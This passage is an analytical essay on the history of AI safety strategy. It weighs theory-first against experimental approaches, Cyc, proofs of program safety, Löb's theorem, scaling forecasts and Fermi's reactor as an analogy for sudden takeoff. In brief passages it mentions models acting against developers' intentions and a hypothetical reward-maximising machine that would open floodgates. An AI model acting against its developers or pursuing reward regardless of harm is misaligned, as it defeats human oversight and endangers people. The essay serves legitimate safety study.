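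He admitted that Friendly AI "looks impossible right now", though he thought it might still be the only way to a good future. A reader then pointed out that Wang's position is hardly a reason to fund AGI, even if it may be a reason not to fund safety theory. In Wang's view, nobody can design a safe AGI, and making one is like raising a child, but with far more uncertainty about the result. Someone objected that most children turn out average, not monstrous, and was asked in reply how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

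Wang was right that a theory can be about the wrong kind of machine. The institute had hoped to see from an AI's code what it was trying to do, as one might with Deep Blue. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can simply read its aims from them.

### Christiano's case for studying existing methods

In November 2016 Paul Christiano suggested working on the kind of learning systems that already existed. He called an AGI "prosaic" if people could build it by applying more computing power to known methods, without a fundamentally new idea about intelligence. He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, and even a different sort of AGI would probably use many of the same techniques. This gave researchers a concrete kind of system to try to *align*, which means making it do what people want.

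Christiano disagreed that safety researchers had to wait for a baby AGI. He thought having one might make them several times faster but would not suddenly show them how to solve the problem. He also put a limit on the value of waiting. Even if the right method depended entirely on some unknown detail of the future AGI, researchers could bet now on the most likely version of that detail. If that version had a probability of one in four, knowing the detail in advance would make their work at most four times as efficient.

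Christiano also disagreed with MIRI, as the institute was now called. Some of its researchers thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that people first needed to understand intelligence much better. Christiano answered that showing a problem is unsolvable requires ruling out every possible solution, and nobody was close to doing that. He added that if MIRI were right, it would be extremely useful to know, because people would then have to agree not to build such systems.

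In the earlier debate, "theory" usually meant theory about an ideal design, and "experiment" meant building something new. Christiano showed that researchers could develop theory about ordinary machine learning before the dangerous systems arrived.

### How the field chose experiment

Others were moving the same way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, such as how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects while it pursues its objective. Christiano, a co-author, later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021).

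MIRI started a machine-learning project too. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presented the project to a general audience, on the assumption that future AGI might have a lot in common with the learning systems of the time. Taylor et al. (2016) described eight research areas for it, but insisted that solutions must also work for far more capable systems. A method that works only because the AI has not discovered some fact or thought of some strategy would not be good enough in the long term.

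In 2019 several future founders of Anthropic worked out *scaling laws*, which describe how AI performance improves predictably with bigger models and more data. They drew on these results when they led the work on the language model GPT-3. With the success of large models, an AGI built from known methods began to look much more likely, and safety researchers could now experiment on systems that held conversations and wrote code.

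Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave the fullest case for experiment. The company argued that science rarely moves quickly without close contact with the thing it studies. People who only theorise can easily become fixed on problems that never arise and miss ones that do. This would justify experiments on small, cheap models, but Anthropic thought safety researchers also needed *frontier* models, the most capable ones available. It gave four reasons:

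- Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only with large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself according to written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence, and that evidence will probably have to come from large models.

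The best argument for frontier research is also the most worrying, which is that the worst problems may appear only in near-human systems. If so, experiments on weaker systems are safe partly because they leave out what researchers most need to know. Anthropic did not want safety research to speed up the release of dangerous technology, but it feared that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying outdated systems. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It also warned that even if AI safety is unsolvable, the problem might look easy until very powerful systems exist.

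OpenAI goes further and treats public release as part of the experiment. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), the company explains that it used to imagine AGI arriving in one sudden jump, which made it sensible to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution, as it did when it first held back the language model GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of more useful systems, so it learns how to make the next one safe from the current one. It calls this *iterative deployment*. As in Goertzel's disagreement with the institute, whether experience with weak AI is worth having depends on how suddenly AGI arrives.

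OpenAI did add that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it might test riskier systems in secure settings or release them only to trusted users. But Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting its history and thought the new page leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

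### What MIRI's authors say now

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives its author's views rather than the whole organisation's, made three objections that date back to the old dispute.

Continuous progress can still be fast. OpenAI expects the future to differ from today more than today differs from the 1500s, and expects the change to begin within a few years. People could predict such a change accurately and still be unable to manage it. This is a fair criticism, because Goertzel's plan needed both a smooth rise in ability and enough time to study early systems and agree on a theory.

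The author also rejected the idea that being scientific means running the experiment, arguing that we can use theories to make predictions from existing evidence and that nobody has a scientific duty to test a prediction that everyone will die. For example, the author cited the past 50,000 years of life on Earth as evidence that more intelligent minds have an advantage over less intelligent ones. That history is good evidence that intelligence brings power, but much weaker evidence about what a trained AI would do with that power.

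The last objection was to OpenAI's hope that strong AI will help to solve alignment. Nobody knows how capable an AI must be to do that, how capable it must be to cause a global catastrophe, or whether there is any gap between the two levels. The MIRI author therefore wanted developers to stop racing towards superintelligence until they could show that their systems would not kill everyone.

This is a change of strategy since 2010, when the institute thought a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce and hoped instead to finish the theory in time and develop Friendly AI. The 2025 author wants companies to wait until the theory is finished.

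### Goertzel's plan by late 2026

People have built the early systems, though they resemble Goertzel's scientists' helpers more than his toddlers. Language models assist with research, programming and office work, and none of the weaker ones went through a hard takeoff. This counts in Goertzel's favour. Anyone who had stopped all work in 2010 for fear that a simple learning system might suddenly become superhuman would have been wrong about the systems that followed.

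Researchers are also studying how these systems behave, as he wanted. OpenAI's *Research and releases* includes a framework for investigating and disclosing cases where a model acts against its developers' intentions, with six initial reports. It also includes initial guidelines for *safety cases*, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough. Experimental work of this sort could lead to a theory.

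There is still no theory of safe AI. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it did not yet fully understand how ability, safety and alignment were related. Developers have many useful methods, but none lets them predict how a much stronger system will behave.

Humanity has not made a collective decision about the next step either, and companies have kept building stronger systems while the research continues. In a later statement of its principles, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to make sure they have sufficiently solved serious alignment problems. This resembles Goertzel's last step, but OpenAI describes it as still to come.

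The theory-first side can therefore accept that the toddler AIs were safe and still say that its main warning was correct. It predicted that trying whatever works would produce ability faster than understanding, and this happened. Even safety experiments contributed to it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as alignment research and helped make chatbots commercially valuable. Goertzel's plan would have let people reconsider once they had a theory, but it didn't require them to wait for one.

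This answer lacks evidence that waiting would have produced the theory. The institute worked on Friendly AI for years without solving it, and some of its early work concerned machines quite unlike the ones people eventually built. Experiments have at least given theorists real systems to explain. But a developer who wants to learn from weak systems before building strong ones has to be willing to stop between the two, and Goertzel himself pointed out in 2012 that stopping a project is much harder than starting one.

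## Can general intelligence be reached without running programs that learn?

If an AI project is so hard to stop once it has begun, a cautious developer might prefer never to run a dangerous program. Developers could write a machine's knowledge by hand, so that it needs to learn less, or prove that a program is safe before they run it. They could also run only small, narrow or already trained systems and learn what they can from those.

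Any machine with general intelligence would be a learning program, however its makers built it, because general intelligence includes the ability to learn. Abstaining from running learning programs can therefore only mean reaching that machine without running risky ones along the way, or knowing enough about it beforehand to switch it on safely.

### Writing the knowledge by hand

In the paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing (1950) estimated how long it would take to program an adult mind directly. He thought a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in the test. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people working at his speed would need fifty years if they never had to throw anything away, and he wanted a faster method.

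Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, which would make it easy to imitate. Experimenters would build one child machine, see how well it learned and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be quicker, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it. Teachers would reward the machine to make it more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punish it to make it less likely. They would also need to give instructions in some language, since a reward or punishment carries very little information. Turing had taught one simple machine a few things in this way, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

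He also saw a disadvantage. The teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, even if he could partly predict its behaviour. People who use a computer for calculation, by contrast, try to know exactly what state it is in at every moment. Premises 3 and 4 of the dilemma come from the teacher's ignorance.

In 1984, after Eurisko, Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense directly as statements of logic. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called this a very classic approach, whose concept Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised. Lenat (1995) gave examples: nobody eats while asleep; a person's nose is normally visible, but the heart is hidden; and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Books rarely mention such things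 because every reader knows them.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's specialists found these facts by looking for places in ordinary text where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. For example, if someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is wet, readers know the head is the horse's, but if "its roof" is wet, they know the roof is the barn's. The specialist would note that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and then make each rule as general as possible, such as that animals have heads and that anything with a head usually has only one.

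Cyc could then combine the rules. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether that person is smiling. Cyc has rules that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that the achievements of people you love make you happy, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is *not* smiling, derives a contradiction and concludes that they are. All these rules have exceptions, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof, but Cyc can show every step of it.

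The main difficulty was speed, because a logic that can express almost anything people say is very slow to reason with. Lenat's team therefore wrote specialised reasoning methods, such as one for quadratic equations and another for balancing chemical equations. By 2023 there were more than 1,100. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they did it so quickly and often wrote another method. A general theorem prover remained as a last resort until the team noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. They turned it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

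By 2023 Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years, two-thirds of the 3,000 that Turing estimated, so it was close to the project he thought would be too slow. It contained tens of millions of handwritten statements and had some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described work with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies and explain why each was suitable. But Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, and that chatbots were faster and better at conversation. Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, put its cost at 200 million dollars and found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence.

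Chemistry exams allow a rough comparison with learned systems. In the early 2000s a company called Vulcan hired three teams, including Lenat's company Cycorp, to enter 70 pages of a first-year college chemistry course into their systems. This cost about $10,000 a page, according to Xconomy's *Vulcan's "Digital Aristotle" Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*. The teams also had to translate the exam questions into formal language. The systems' marks were comparable to 3 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam, which American students take for college credit. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the language model GPT-4 scored 4 on a simulated version of the whole exam, without training aimed at it. GPT-4 also passed a simulated bar exam and got 87.5% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun puzzles like the one about the horse and the barn.

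Cyc was still better at explaining its answers. Lenat and Marcus complained that the chatbots of 2023 invented references and could not soundly explain how they reached their answers. They proposed having Cyc check a language model's claims and having the model draft new rules for Cyc. Lenat had also expected Cyc to start learning on its own, by reading, once it contained enough knowledge. So his plan still relied on a learning program, but delayed it and gave it a better-documented starting point.

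### Why early learning programs stalled

Turing's method of educating a child machine also disappointed people for a long time. Hall (2007) estimated in *Self-improving AI* that this should take less than 1% of the effort of programming an adult mind, yet nobody had managed it in half a century. Many researchers had concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". Their favourite examples were AM and Eurisko, although Hall thought these programs had come closest to the kind of learning people wanted.

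Hall noticed a division among the early programs. Some learned from experience, but only within an area that their programmers had marked out. Others covered many areas, but "learned" only when someone programmed them. He discussed several reasons for this:

- Every structure that a program builds gives it more combinations to search through, so useful ones become harder to find.
- A program that writes code has to understand what the code is for, and this can require almost any fact about the world.
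- A learner needs an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to prefer some kinds of answer to others. A strong bias makes it learn quickly but narrowly, and a weak one makes it too slow for large problems.

Hall did not think these reasons were decisive. Evolution also has to search more combinations as organisms become more complex, so by the same argument it should have stalled at single-celled life. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways of thinking, but a scientific community includes people with many different biases, and sooner or later one of them finds an approach that works. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement was possible but would probably take a community of AIs, each as able as a research scientist, so a takeoff would be slower than some people feared.

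Language models ended the division Hall described, since they learn from data and cover many areas. Their training text also supplied much of the knowledge about the world that earlier code-writing programs lacked. Those programs had stalled for fifty years, but their record was a poor guide to what language models could do. Hall expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but in 2023 GPT-4 could already solve 67% of the Python problems in a standard test.

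People have spent forty years and a great deal of money writing knowledge by hand, yet learned systems have overtaken handwritten ones at common sense, the subject Cyc was built to cover. Premise 1 is therefore true for anyone who wants to build AGI in the foreseeable future. Cyc's failure does not prove that nobody could ever write a general intelligence by hand. A better notation might help, and so might AI systems that did most of the writing, though these would themselves be learning programs.

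### Proving a program safe before running it

A mathematical proof might show what a program will do before anyone runs it. Turing gave an example of why testing alone may not be enough. He had written a small program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its answers how it would respond to an untried number. Someone who reads the code can predict those responses much better.

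But no method of reading code can work for every program. Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program will ever do a particular harmful thing, such as opening the floodgates of a dam. For any program Q that has no access to the floodgates, a programmer could write a new program that runs Q and opens the gates if Q ever finishes. The new program does harm if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes. This is the *halting problem*, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself finish, and then did the opposite.

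This rules out a checker that is right about *every* program. People can still prove particular programs safe, and some proofs are easy. For example, a program that can only add numbers and print the result will never open a floodgate. Programmers can write code that is easy to prove things about, and run only what they have proved safe. They can also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Computer scientists have proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires.

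People can also get around the halting problem when a program runs for a limited time. If they know its inputs, they can simulate every step and see whether it does any harm. But simulating a learning program means running it, which carries all the risks of testing it in a sandbox.

### The Gödel machine

The most ambitious design for a provably improving program is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described how it would work:

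1. **Initial code.** The programmers give the machine an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a *proof searcher*. The problem solver can be quite bad.
2. **Axioms.** They also give it a list of statements to reason from. These describe how each instruction changes the hardware, what the initial code is, how the environment may behave and what counts as success. Success is a number called *utility*. It is usually the expected sum of all future rewards, E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)], where t is the present moment and T is the end of the machine's life.
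3. **Proof search.** The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. It gives each one a limited time, then starts another round with longer limits and more programs. Each candidate consists of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof that the rewrite is useful.
4. **The test.** The proof has to show that u(switch now) > u(do not switch), where u is utility. "Do not switch" means leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
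5. **Rewrite.** If the proof succeeds and there is still time to act on it, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

In step 4's comparison, the value of continuing to search already includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. If the machine can prove that switching now is worth more than waiting, it is not settling for a small improvement that would block a larger one. Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is optimal in this sense, provided that the axioms do not contradict each other. The machine only has to determine which utility is larger, without calculating either exactly. For instance, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment the change takes.

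Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful, and a real one would also miss those whose proofs take too long to find. This matters a lot in practice, because almost everything that has made AI more capable since 2003 came from trying changes that nobody could prove would work. Schmidhuber did not think it mattered much, since people could not prove the missed improvements useful either. The self-rewriting agents of the 2020s are named after the Gödel machine but keep an edit because it does well on tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found that even high scores on coding tests did not reliably identify the agents with the most potential for further improvement.

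A working Gödel machine would not necessarily be safe either. Schmidhuber imagined an environment in which the machine gets the most reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. It could easily prove that it should stop its slow preparations and start pressing. The proof would be just as valid if the lever opened a floodgate, unless the programmers had accounted for floods in the utility function.

### Trusting a successor

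Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described another difficulty in 2013. Suppose an AI acts only if it can prove the action is safe, and one possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule. The first AI cannot check all the successor's future actions, because the successor may be smarter and will face situations nobody has foreseen. The natural alternative is to reason in general that the successor acts only on what it can prove, and that whatever it can prove is true.

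A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this if both AIs use the same axioms and rules of proof, T. In the terms of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), T trusts itself about a statement φ if it can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it can also prove φ, so T can trust itself only about statements it can already prove.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ be the sentence "if T proves ψ, then φ is true".

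1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T can also prove that it proves ψ, and by putting these two facts together it can prove φ.
2. T can follow the reasoning in step 1, so it can prove "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
3. T trusts itself about φ, so it can replace "T proves φ" with "φ is true". It has now proved "if T proves ψ, then φ is true".
4. But that sentence is ψ. So T has proved ψ, and by step 1 it can prove φ.

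If T could prove, for every statement φ, that φ is true whenever T proves it, then T would also prove "0 = 1". An AI that reasoned using T could then prove any action safe.

The first AI can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation reasons less powerfully than the one before. Other solutions have their own problems. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studied one approach that lets an AI put off an important task forever. Each day, the AI can prove that its future self will do the task, so it does nothing.

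The AI could also keep part of itself fixed. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, would require a proof for every change a program makes to itself, which makes it possible to prove things about the whole system. If the program that checks those proofs never changes, it does not have to verify its own replacement. Lenat did something similar when he prevented Eurisko's heuristics from changing part of its code. However, the AI can never improve the protected part.

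Löb's theorem also applies less widely than it first seems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two systems of logic that avoid the problem by changing the usual assumptions about knowledge and belief. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note that the theorem does not affect agents who reason with probabilities instead of proofs, and sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties as they change. Language models do not decide what to do by proving theorems, so the theorem is no reason to think they cannot build good successors. It is an obstacle for people who hoped for mathematical certainty about a long series of self-improving machines.

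### What would the proof have to show?

Goertzel doubted that an AGI could be proved safe in his 2010 essay on the "Scary Idea", which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published. He argued that any proof about a computer in the real world has to assume something about physics, and physicists sometimes change their minds. Nor could a proof rule out, in his example, aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before coming down to eat everyone. He suspected that any design simple enough to prove safe would need far too much computing power, and that a practical AGI would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He also noted that nobody knew how to define "safety" or "friendliness" as a goal precise enough for a proof.

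The objection about physics is true but weak. Engineers make the same assumptions when they build a bridge, and Goertzel's aliens would be as much of a problem for his own plan of learning by experiment. His point about defining safety is much harder to answer.

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a research programme called *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may be probabilistic, for example showing that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below some limit. The programme deals with part of Goertzel's objection about physics, because its assumptions are written down for people to examine and correct.

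The programme does not require people to stop running learning programs. AI was expected to help write the world models and find the proofs. The AI under test can also be a trained network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check what it proposes to do.

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong in 2024 that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world itself. To prove much about what an AI would do to people, researchers would need models of human bodies and societies far more accurate than any that exist, along with measurements that nobody can make. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had made the related argument that an AI that acts on proofs has to start with assumptions about how likely different environments are, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations.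 The criticism seems right for an AI that gives people advice about anything they ask. It is less of a problem for an AI that controls a warehouse robot, where a few measurements of speed and distance may be enough.

The old objection that the proofs would be too long for anyone to find or check is no longer convincing. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

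People can rely on this result without reading 17 million lines, as long as they trust the checking program, which is fairly small, and make sure that the statement at the end is the Riemann hypothesis. They can check the statement because mathematicians agreed long ago on what the hypothesis means and can write it in a few lines.

Safety has no such statement. The rule "the AI never causes a person's death" would forbid an AI to give medical advice, because an AI that helps doctors will sometimes recommend an operation that kills the patient. "The AI never makes a death more likely" has the same problem, and it also requires choosing what to compare the AI's actions with. If they are compared with doing nothing, an AI that watches a patient stop breathing and calls nobody has obeyed the rule. Someone could list exceptions, but they would have to think of every important one in advance. Although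 a computer can check that a proof matches its specification, it can't check whether the specification matches what people want.

Narrow specifications are still useful. Engineers can state exactly what it means for a program never to write outside its own folder, or for a robot arm to slow down when someone is near. Proofs that a system meets such specifications could make a sandbox much more reliable, but they would not show that an AI is safe to let out of it.

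Finding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis also took a learning program. If people ever prove advanced AI safe, they will probably need systems like Claude to write the proofs, so somebody will have to run those systems first.

### Running only small, narrow or already trained systems

A developer could also accept that learning is necessary but stay well below the level where danger might begin. Part of this research involves no AI. Logicians worked out the consequences of Löb's theorem with pen and paper, years before anyone had an AI that could build a successor. Researchers can find a problem this way without risk, but they can't tell from theory alone whether the machines people build will have it.

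*Interpretability* research, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained network, can start with very small models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained one to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock face. They found that it had learned to turn the numbers into waves and combine them using rules from trigonometry. Nobody had programmed this method or expected to find it. The experiment was harmless, and it showed that people can sometimes discover exactly how a network works.

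However, researchers cannot learn how deception works inside a network by studying one that only adds numbers, because it has no plans and no information about people. They need a model capable of deceiving someone. They can study one that has finished training and no longer changes, which removes the risk that it will gain new abilities from further training during the experiment, but someone had to train it first.

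Scaling studies use small models to try to predict how well large ones will perform. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 is a successful example. The company trained a series of smaller models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and measured their *loss*, or how badly they predicted the next piece of text. It then fitted the curve L = aCᵇ + c, where C is the computing power and c is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to predict the model's final loss very accurately.

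A model's loss does not show which tasks it can do, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. It based these predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

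The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. If they never solve a problem, there is no curve to extend, so the method works least well for abilities that only a large model has, which are the ones that matter most in a search for dangerous abilities. Sometimes the curve also changes direction. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Several models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did much better, the opposite of what anyone relying on the smaller models would have predicted.

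OpenAI could check its predictions about GPT-4 only by training it. Researchers can use small models to predict what a large one will do, and the prediction may be good enough to justify calling off a training run. But they can't find out whether the method works at that size unless someone trains the large model.

This changes step 6 of the dilemma. A laboratory that refuses to train anything large can still study the powerful models other companies have already released, and researchers could do so for years without fully understanding them. The laboratory adds little risk of its own, but it relies on others having taken the risk of training those models. If every laboratory stopped training large models today, research could continue on the existing ones, and people would have more time to understand them before deciding whether to build the next one.

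## Could a self-improving program gain ability suddenly?

People who build AI in small steps can stop when a step goes badly, as long as the system doesn't gain a lot of ability between one check and the next. Yudkowsky has argued for twenty years that a self-improving program might make such a sudden gain even if its programmers work slowly and steadily. His main example is a nuclear reactor.

### The reactor and its multiplication factor

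Yudkowsky (2006) used the first nuclear chain reaction as an example in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft he published in 2008. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". At that time physicists needed weeks to split a handful of nuclei. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite under the stands of a Chicago stadium and produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

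When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may split other nuclei. In a reactor, the multiplication factor k is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. In a self-improving program such as Eurisko, which modified its own heuristics, k is the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to.

If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more on average, those lead to 0.81, and the series dies out. The total, counting the original improvement, is 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), or 10. At k = 0.99 the total is 100, and at k = 0.9994 it is about 1,667. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit.

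When k is above 1, activity grows by a factor of k each cycle. Fermi's reactor reached k = 1.0006, so its activity doubled every ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,156 cycles. Nuclear cycles are so short that each doubling took only a minute or two.

Yudkowsky's first lesson was that slow research can still produce a fast AI, just as the physicists took years to build the reactor but the reaction then ran at the speed of neutrons. His second was that gradual work can have an abrupt result. The team added layers one at a time, each much like the last, and one of them took k past 1.

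He also thought that AI could have much stronger feedback than people or evolution. People get better at learning but can't redesign their brains, whereas an AI might rewrite any part of itself. He admitted that he assumed large jumps partly because this was the cautious assumption when planning safety measures. If he found a problem where slow progress was the cautious assumption, he would want a plan that still worked if an AI stayed near human level for years. His argument is therefore a reason to prepare for a jump, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

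### What Fermi's team could measure

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how Fermi's team forecast the critical size of their reactor while they were building it, before they reached that size.

Uranium gives off a few neutrons on its own. When k is below 1, each of these starts a chain of fissions that dies out, and the chains get longer as k approaches 1. Every night the team left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. Fermi then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this reading. The result would fall to zero at the size where the chains stopped dying out.

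| Layers built | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last column's values for layers 47 and 51 reaches zero near layer 55, and one through the values for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero near layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57. Well before the critical layer, they had put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile, and they removed the strips once a day to check their progress. Any one strip could keep k below 1.

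In a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum, Fermi wrote that the team had also built and tested thirty piles too small for a chain reaction before starting the full-sized one.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits the team's success to their understanding of the reaction. The pile had no concrete containment building, and high school dropouts waiting for their military call-up stacked many of the blocks. But Fermi knew which movement of the last control rod would start the reaction, and he announced it beforehand. He also knew that raising k, the neutron multiplication factor, by another 0.65% or so would have made the pile explode, and he went no further than 1.0006.

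This is right about the theory but undervalues the nightly readings. Fermi found that forecasts from the smaller experiments had underestimated the finished pile's k by about 0.003 or 0.004, roughly half the margin between a working reactor and an explosion. Someone who relied on the forecasts alone and aimed for a k close to the upper limit could have exceeded it. The supplement acknowledges that even good physicists can be wrong. The explosion in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was three times as powerful as its designers expected, because they wrongly thought one form of lithium in the fuel would not react.

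OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss from much smaller models was a little like Fermi's work with his thirty piles. But Fermi also had a theory that explained why a number he was measuring had to reach zero at the critical point. Nobody knows of a loss value at which self-improvement would start to sustain itself.

### How long each cycle takes

A reactor just above k = 1 is easy to control. Fermi reported that the activity doubled about once a minute with all the cadmium removed, but the book's supplement gives two minutes. The operators could hold the power steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then, mostly to make up for changes in air pressure.

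They had this much time because a small fraction of the neutrons appear seconds after the fission that produces them. Without these delayed neutrons, a cycle in a graphite reactor takes about a thousandth of a second, so at the same k the activity would double in about one second. k determines whether the reaction grows, but how fast it grows also depends on the length of the cycle.

If each cycle requires a company to spend six months training a new AI model, the rate of improvement would take 578 years to double at k = 1.0006. Even at k = 2, it would double only every six months, which is extremely fast by a government's standards but too slow for a takeoff over a weekend.

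For a takeoff in hours, improvements would have to take effect within minutes, and k would have to be well above 1 counting only those quick improvements. An AI agent can make quick changes by editing its own code or instructions. But if the underlying language model stays the same, the agent may soon run out of useful edits, as Eurisko did. A takeoff over a weekend is therefore unlikely with current methods of building AI, unless someone finds a quick way to improve the model itself.

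The reactor also differs from a self-improving program in that its k stays nearly the same while the activity grows, because fissions do not add uranium to the pile. An improvement to an AI changes the program that looks for the next improvement, which may raise k, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries, which may lower k. A k of 0.9 this year would therefore give developers only weak evidence about k next year. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* also treats the two processes as different in nature.

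### The difference between chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's other argument for a jump comes from evolution. In 2006 he pointed out that human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex. Natural selection enlarged human brains gradually, but the practical results were enormous.

If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* makes a more recent version of this argument by comparing human and chimpanzee brains. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no special engineering module that explains how they reached the Moon. The human brain is a larger and slightly better version of the same brain. If a modest change in size took our ancestors past a threshold, a modest change might do the same for AI. Nobody knows what the threshold was, though it may have been language,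 abstract thought, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. So nobody can tell how close a current AI is to such a threshold.

One good reply is that *Homo sapiens* lived for well over 200,000 years before anyone farmed, with brains much like ours. Larger brains were necessary for the Moon landing, but most of the later progress came from people teaching each other what earlier generations had learned. If the great change was the ability to accumulate knowledge, a language model already has much of the benefit, because it is trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The supplement itself accepts that, for this reason, language and science may not act as thresholds for AI.

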